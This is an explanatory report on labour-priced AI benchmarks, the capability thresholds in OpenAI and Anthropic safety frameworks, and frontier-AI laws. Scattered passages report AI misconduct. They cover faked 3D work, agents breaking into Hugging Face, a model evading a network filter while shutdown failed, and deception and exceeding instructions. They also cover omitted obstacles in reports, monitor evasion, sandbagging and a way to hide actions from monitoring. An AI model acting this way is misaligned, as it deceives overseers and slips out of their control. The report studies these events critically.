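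## Tests built from paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, regardless of what the work is worth. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 also price the work. OpenAI based GDPval, named after gross domestic product, on the work of professionals in high-earning occupations. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI based the Remote Labor Index mostly on projects that freelancers had already sold. Both benchmarks still measure capability rather than revenue, but a higher score should mean that AI can do more of the work people pay for.

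Scores on the two tests differ widely. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. By July, it had completed 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard a client would accept.

### How GDPval works

OpenAI wanted a measure that would register progress before AI was widely adopted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on usage and growth lag behind what a technology can do.

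GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, GDPval includes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An AI model labelled every task in the US Labor Department's description of an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by importance and frequency.

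Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with supporting files, and a finished product made by an expert. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote for a potential client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must look up the relevant health standards online.

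GDPval's prices are estimates, because nobody bought these products. OpenAI multiplied the time each task takes by the median hourly wage in that occupation. The 220 tasks it made public take an average of 404 minutes and have an average price of $361.

To score a model, OpenAI shows the request and two or more unlabelled products to an expert in the same occupation, who ranks the products. Each comparison takes over an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from which model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so even a model that was clearly better than the professionals would probably lose some comparisons.

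If there were no ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 50%. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means that, on tasks like these, experts usually liked its work at least as much as a professional's, not that it can do 84.9% of the work in these occupations.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5 at about 39%. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a test on which a rival's model came first. By February 2026, the top score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported the 84.9% figure, along with 83.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.4.

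New tasks suggest that these high scores may not carry over fully to unfamiliar work. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made tasks to AI developers, tested five models on the public GDPval tasks and on an extended set of its own:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
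| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model did worse on Mercor's tasks, perhaps because those tasks are harder. But that alone wouldn't obviously explain why Fable 5 came last on the public set and first on Mercor's. The other four models may have benefited more from training on tasks like the public ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Mercor has an interest in showing that public tests are inadequate and doesn't explain on its leaderboard how it scored the models.

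### GDPval's absence from the Astra launch

Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra in either the launch post or the system card, a technical report on the model's safety. The launch tables do include results from other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, BenchCAD and several internal tests. A week later, OpenAI advertised Astra to businesses as the best model for complex work, again without a GDPval score.

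OpenAI had stopped reporting its own GDPval scores before Astra came out, so the lack of a score doesn't mean that Astra did badly on the test. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July launch post for the previous model, used GDPval-AA instead, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was 12 points behind Fable 5 on that version, which is close to a tie.

Saturation is a more likely reason for the change. GPT-5.5 had beaten GPT-5.4 by less than two points, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro had scored lower than either, so a developer couldn't advertise much progress with the test. As Tech Trenches concedes, the missing score also doesn't count against the claim that Astra is AGI, since even a very high score on one-off tasks wouldn't have shown that it is.

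But the change also removed a useful comparison with human work. As Brand and Burnham explain, Artificial Analysis has an AI judge compare models' work with other models' work and doesn't use the human products. Its ratings can show that Sol is about as good as Fable 5, but not whether either is as good as an accountant. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter depends on comparing AI with humans.

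### The Remote Labor Index

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers on Upwork to provide samples of past projects, paying an average of $41 for each. They added some projects from elsewhere and had 240 after checking and cleaning the collection. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

The projects cost an average of $633 and took an average of 28.9 hours, according to the people who did them. The medians are lower, at $200 and 11.5 hours, because a few large projects raise the averages. The work takes longer than GDPval's tasks but pays less, averaging about $22 an hour compared with $54. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another is to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for a particular group of instruments.

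Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The AI's work passes if it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The evaluators agree about 94% of the time, although high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

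The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the latest leaders as Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026) put Fable 5 at 16.1%, about one project more.

Some of the improvement comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had an hour per project and little suitable software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, three times the limit for Opus 4.8, because its tokens cost more. Nobody has published a run of the old models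 under the new conditions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

The pass mark may also make progress look more sudden than it was. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found that AI was mostly improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in a few. Their tasks exclude the images and video that make up much of the Remote Labor Index, but gradual improvement could still produce a sharp rise in the automation rate. If many projects fall just short of what a client would accept, a small gain in quality will make a lot of them acceptable.

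### Why one model gets 85% and 6%

Most GDPval tasks require a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which language models produce fairly well. Remote Labor Index projects often need several visual products that fit together, and one bad part can make a client reject the whole project.

Suppose a model has an 85% chance of getting any single part right, and its successes are independent. It would produce an acceptable one-part quote 85% of the time. But the earbuds project has six parts, one 3D model and five animations, so the chance of getting them all right would be:

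0.85⁶ ≈ 38%

If the model is weaker at visual work and gets each part right only 63% of the time, its chance of completing the project falls to about 6%. Real errors aren't independent, since a badly shaped 3D model would spoil all five animations. Even so, the example shows how a model can get most parts right and still complete very few projects.

The failures that Scale Labs recorded in earlier systems fit this explanation. About 46% of failed projects had amateurish work, 36% were incomplete, 18% had broken or missing files and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way.

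Task length seems to matter less than one might expect. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and got worse as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the work had taken a person. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The Remote Labor Index results are also a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to freelance work in general.

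Both tests give the model nearly all the context it needs, so missing context doesn't explain much of the gap either. It matters more for the difference between these tests and a real job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse. An employee often has to ask people for such details, which neither test allows.

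GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have different pass standards, but GDPval's is not always easier to meet. In GDPval, a model's work can beat the human's even if no client would have accepted either, and it can lose even if it is usable. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about half of its products as acceptable but not as good as the human's.

GPT-5.5's 85% on GDPval probably overstates how much office work it could do alone, and its 6% on the Remote Labor Index understates how useful it would be to an office that doesn't need work such as animation. In *Remote Labor Index*, Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info", and outsiders can inspect only 10 of its 240 projects. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored nearly perfectly on both tests, people would still plan work, delegate it to AI and check the results, as many programmers already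 do.

### From a finished task to a company's profit

Checking takes up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks a model to do a task, checks the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a task that took an expert 404, so it looked 90 times faster. But checking took another 109 minutes. The first row below is their result for GPT-5, and the other two change only the success rate:

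| Success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 109 minutes | 246 minutes | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 85% | 109 minutes | 61 minutes | 174 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 109 minutes | None | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Even a perfect model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, unless the expert checked its work less carefully. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of AI because an expert could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, but it also favors AI by covering only tasks that somebody has already defined and written down.

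The same reasoning makes the Remote Labor Index look worse as a business proposition. If a client spent the full $150 trying Fable 5 on every project and then hired a freelancer for the 84% that failed, the average cost would be:

$150 + 0.842 × $633 ≈ $683

That is $50 more than hiring the freelancer, not counting the client's time spent checking the work. Many attempts would cost less than the limit, so the true figure should be lower. But a test of what AI can complete doesn't measure which work is worth paying AI to attempt.

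More work doesn't always lead to more products that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap between coding and releases may be smaller than these figures imply. Still, a company that counted lines of code would have greatly overestimated what AI was doing for its customers. AI doesn't always speed up the coding itself either, since METR found that AI tools slowed some experienced developers down.

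McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the share can stay flat while gains grow. A firm that gained 1% last year and 5% this year would answer "yes" both times. The answers also depend on managers knowing what caused a change in profit, which is hard to tell when a company is changing many things at once.

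AI developers can earn money well before their customers do. If a client spent the full $150 on each of 100 Remote Labor Index projects, the developer would receive $15,000, including about $12,600 for work the client rejected. Such a client wouldn't keep paying for long, but many firms are still experimenting. A developer's revenue can rise because AI is doing more useful work or because customers are paying for more failed attempts, and the automation rate helps distinguish the two.

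### What the tests reward and what they leave out for safety

Both tests favour work that is valuable, easy to judge from a finished file and easy to sell. GDPval leaves out work that involves talking to other people or using a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service, tutoring and anything that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions are sensible if the goal is reliable scores, but they also determine which skills a developer is rewarded for improving.

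Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's GDPval win rate by about five percentage points without changing the model. They told it to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting, and gave it other formatting advice. Customers want tidy documents, so this was a real improvement, but it didn't come from better judgment.

Faked work is a worse problem. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A person who opened the 3D file could see the difference. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Human evaluation is expensive, so developers will be tempted to train models to satisfy a judge like that, which would reward work that only looks finished.

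Neither headline score measures how harmful a failure would be. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing GDPval products as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, that is roughly 18 catastrophic products in every 1,000. A firm that used the work without checking it would save about $360 a task, but catastrophes that cost $20,000 each on average would wipe out that saving. OpenAI's later GDPval scores don't show whether such errors became rarer as the win rate rose.

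A judge who sees only the finished file also can't tell what the agent did along the way. An agent could write an excellent financial report after deleting a client's data or sharing confidential files too widely. OpenAI tests for this separately and reports that, on its internal benchmark of risky computer tasks, Astra produced unintended outcomes 2.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for Sol. The improvement is large if the benchmark is sound, but OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself. Independent evaluators could record unintended actions during GDPval or Remote Labor Index tasks to see whether an agent that completes more work also does more damage.

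Neither test measures the most dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons, because both tests are built from legitimate work. A model can therefore be poor at freelance work and still need strict safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities as "High" under its safety framework. About three months later, the Center for AI Safety reported that the model could complete one freelance project in sixteen.

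## Capability thresholds in the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for dangerous abilities separately from useful ones. Each company has a safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. The same test result can therefore help a company sell a model and require it to delay the model's release. In 2026 OpenAI concluded for the first time that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the top level of its framework. It released Astra two days after announcing that conclusion.

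### From a test result to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model is rated "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it creates a new one. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

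In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI turns a test result into a duty in four steps:

1. It defines the threshold in advance, in words rather than as a test score.
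2. It runs automated tests, each with a warning score that it has also chosen in advance. Experts can investigate further.
3. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. The finding determines the safeguards. A High model needs adequate ones before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and until OpenAI has specified what they are, it must "halt further development".

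OpenAI has the most discretion when it decides what a test score shows about a model's capability. Suppose a model scores 95% on a hacking test with a warning score of 80%. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could recommend safeguards, ask for more research, or decide that the model had seen the answers in training and was less capable than its score suggested. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available.

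AI developers' safety policies commonly include promises to halt development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, and another is a sustained doubling of the speed of AI progress.

### Why a developer might want the score without the finding

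A high score on hacking tests helps sell a model, because security teams will pay for one that finds flaws before attackers do. But a Critical finding also costs the developer money. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models during development adds roughly 20% to the computing they use.

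A developer can advertise the score and still argue that the model falls short of the threshold. Suppose a new model would earn $400 million a month in profit, a Critical finding would delay its release by two months, and releasing it without the extra safeguards would create a 2% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, more than the $800 million in profit lost to the delay. But if the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss would be $200 million. It would then be $600 million better off, on average, if it classified the model below Critical.

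Companies also have reasons to give a borderline model the higher rating. A Critical rating makes the model look unusually powerful to customers and investors, and a company that has just had an embarrassing security failure may want to look careful. OpenAI was in that position in August 2026. During a hacking test in July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

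### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | Said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security | Cyber tests |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold | Break-in and cyber tests |
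| 28 August | Restarted a large run it had paused | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical | Cyber tests |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted | Judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September | Began an 11-day pause in training and internal use | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| 28 September | Was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |
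| 1 October | Resumed training | Judged its new protections sufficient |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Judged its safeguards sufficient |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, often on tasks where it uses tools. OpenAI therefore worried about what its models could reach during training.

The cyber threshold gave OpenAI some early warning. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion the night before publishing it. That was 27 days before Astra's release. OpenAI used the time to isolate test environments, encrypt the model and monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

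Both training pauses, by contrast, followed something a model had already done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra tests as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause specifically to the break-in. In response to the cyber tests, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules. If OpenAI had relied on thresholds alone, it would probably have paused less.

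The July break-in also shows a limit of the Critical threshold, since a model can break into a company long before it can break into almost anything. The break-in involved a different unreleased model, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high and warned that AI might greatly help human hackers before it could automate their work.

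### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development because of the threshold. Between 7 August and 1 September, Astra was only possibly Critical, so the rule did not strictly apply. OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical in the same post that declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

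OpenAI needed time to test Astra and tightened security during the testing, which is an innocent explanation for this order of events. But a developer could also deliberately delay a finding until its safeguards were ready. A rule that took effect as soon as a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold would close this loophole.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's posts at the time of Astra's release still applied the existing framework and did not mention a new version.

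The framework also gives no number for how good the safeguards must be, so an outsider can't tell from it whether Astra's test results are good enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring and account checks, so the overall risk should be lower.

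### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If that rule applied here, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

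TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links the pause to this incident. When training resumed, the models used stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI's own agents had attacked the new defences and found flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI decided for itself that the protections were good enough, and conceded that future models might find other gaps.

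OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

This was OpenAI's most costly safety decision about a finished model that year. A capability threshold did not directly cause it but may have contributed indirectly. The framework treats good alignment as one possible safeguard, so a model with Critical hacking skills and poor alignment would need very strong safeguards of other kinds.

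OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and after a short delay it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In practice, OpenAI may have required a new model to behave about as well as the last one it released. Mowshowitz thinks that isn't enough, because more capable models need to meet a higher standard and their test results become less trustworthy.

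OpenAI now wants a stricter process. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, ideally in a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This would change how developers handle borderline results, because they would have to show that continuing is safe, whereas a threshold requires somebody to show that the model is dangerous enough to need more protection. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI has introduced them as a process, but says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions.

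A more drastic option is to keep a model from the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report of 24 November, in which more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic said that both companies' next models were harder to control and that some might never be released. Neither company had decided to stop releasing models in general. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk. OpenAI's incidents in July and September support this, since both involved models it had not released.

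### Are borderline results rounded up?

When a model's cybersecurity capability was uncertain, OpenAI mostly chose the higher rating. It said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's decision about Astra was also cautious. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. The framework's definition requires success against "many" systems, so OpenAI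 could have argued that these published examples were too few.

The finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was High for AI self-improvement is weaker evidence of caution. The rating means that the model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Astra was the first model OpenAI released with it. But the framework's only specific requirement at this level is High-standard security, and the model already needed at least that for its Critical rating in cybersecurity. By contrast, a Critical rating for self-improvement could stop development.

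Evaluators disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved in biology. OpenAI rated it High, though OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserved a Critical rating but isn't confident.

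He also suspects that the model recognised the tests and did worse on them. This behaviour, called sandbagging, is hard to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to do so. If a model did this without instructions, its result could be too low even if everyone at the company judged it honestly. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting evaluators use a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities, but somebody has to decide how much to add to the test result.

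Anthropic's most borderline judgment was in biology. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible because a model could help such a group a great deal with known weapons without enabling a new one. But OpenAI restricted Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out the higher level, and a similar standard would have made it harder for Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

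### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around safety roadmaps and public risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may accomplish little if a less careful rival takes its place. But companies rarely have a significant lead. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, so by that measure Anthropic had no significant lead and the pledge would not have required it to pause.

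Anthropic paused some work after its models got into outside systems. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. No capability threshold had required these pauses or the ones that followed incidents at OpenAI.

### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up in AI progress.

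Both results can be right. Suppose the index measured shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed.

But Claude also helps with work that people lead. If it made that work 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be:

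1.5 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2.0 times

A small change in an assumption about human-led work, which the index does not measure, is therefore enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. The calculation also omits computing capacity, which could limit progress however quickly the researchers worked.

Another problem is that Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. If the ratings were always slightly too high, the level would be wrong but the trend would still be informative. But part of the apparent rise would not be real if newer models gave higher ratings than older ones to the same material. Human reviewers could check this by rating a random sample from February and August without knowing the dates.

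METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which may meet the twofold threshold. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether this crosses the threshold depends on whether all the acceleration counts or only the part due to AI, and on how long it has to last. Mowshowitz suggests that the faster progress may partly reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

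OpenAI set a much higher threshold. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. An advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four, while a twofold speed-up would cut it only to ten. Waiting for proof is also risky at that speed, because if OpenAI needed three months to be sure, it would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it applied the rule. There is an earlier trigger, a superhuman AI research scientist, but OpenAI would have to recognise that a model had reached that level.

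Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues suggest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that planners should reconsider slower forecasts if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They regard this kind of measure as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, but warn that companies may be reluctant to publish it on their own. A company that reported 50% could attract the attention of both investors and regulators.

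### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's pause condition is one of three clauses that tie a developer's conduct to its competitors:

| Clause | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A careful rival with good values comes close to AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards |
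| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Anthropic has no significant lead | Anthropic need not pause |

The charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it is the most generous. Under the charter, a typical condition would be that the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have to judge the rival's chances and values, then give up a business in which Amazon alone has invested $50 billion, so it has a strong incentive to find that the condition isn't met. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Greg Brockman believes, the promise is irrelevant because no rival could get there first.

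OpenAI's framework limits how far it can lower its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Because this last condition is relative, OpenAI could keep lowering its safeguards as the rival lowers its own. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a competitor released a similar model with safeguards rated 6, OpenAI could drop to 7. If the competitor then dropped to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Only the requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

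These clauses also require a company to know how capable its rivals' models are. Public scores describe released models, and employees say both companies have much stronger ones in development. Anthropic could therefore believe it was ahead of OpenAI when it wasn't, or decide against a pause because of a rival that was actually behind.

Competition doesn't always weaken safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that fully separating data centres from the internet would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's policy is less drastic than full separation, because its systems keep some network connections. Both companies had had incidents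 of their own, so neither was necessarily responding to the other.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see test results before a release and examine models that the company keeps for internal use. They could also report when a company leaves a finding unresolved for weeks or redefines "sustained" after seeing the data.

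Early results suggest that internal access helps outside reviewers find weaknesses. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An outsider testing only the public model would have had little chance of finding it. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses.

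Evaluation is a weaker check when the company sets the terms of access, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report showed. An evaluator who depends on the company for future access may also hesitate to embarrass it. Sarma and colleagues recommend long-term funding for evaluation based outside the leading AI companies. An embedded evaluator could still count as outside the company if an independent body paid its staff and the company couldn't end its access or veto its findings.

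Even then, the company would keep the final decision unless it gave the evaluator power to delay a release. Jackson praises OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not make that decision. If OpenAI had chosen to release the model, an evaluator with access but no power to delay a release could only have warned the public.

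## Laws that apply above a revenue or computing threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has been able to fine large AI developers that violate their own frameworks. The state identifies large developers by their revenue and the computing power they use to train a model. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two thresholds. The European Union relies mainly on computing power, with a lower threshold, and has no revenue test.

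| Law | Revenue test | Training computing | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above $500 million | Above 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report serious incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above $500 million | Above 10^26 | Much the same, but report within 72 hours and register with the state | 1 January 2027 |
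| Illinois, SB 315 | Above $500 million | Above 10^26 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | None | Above 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

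### Who counts as large

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois kept both thresholds in the final law.

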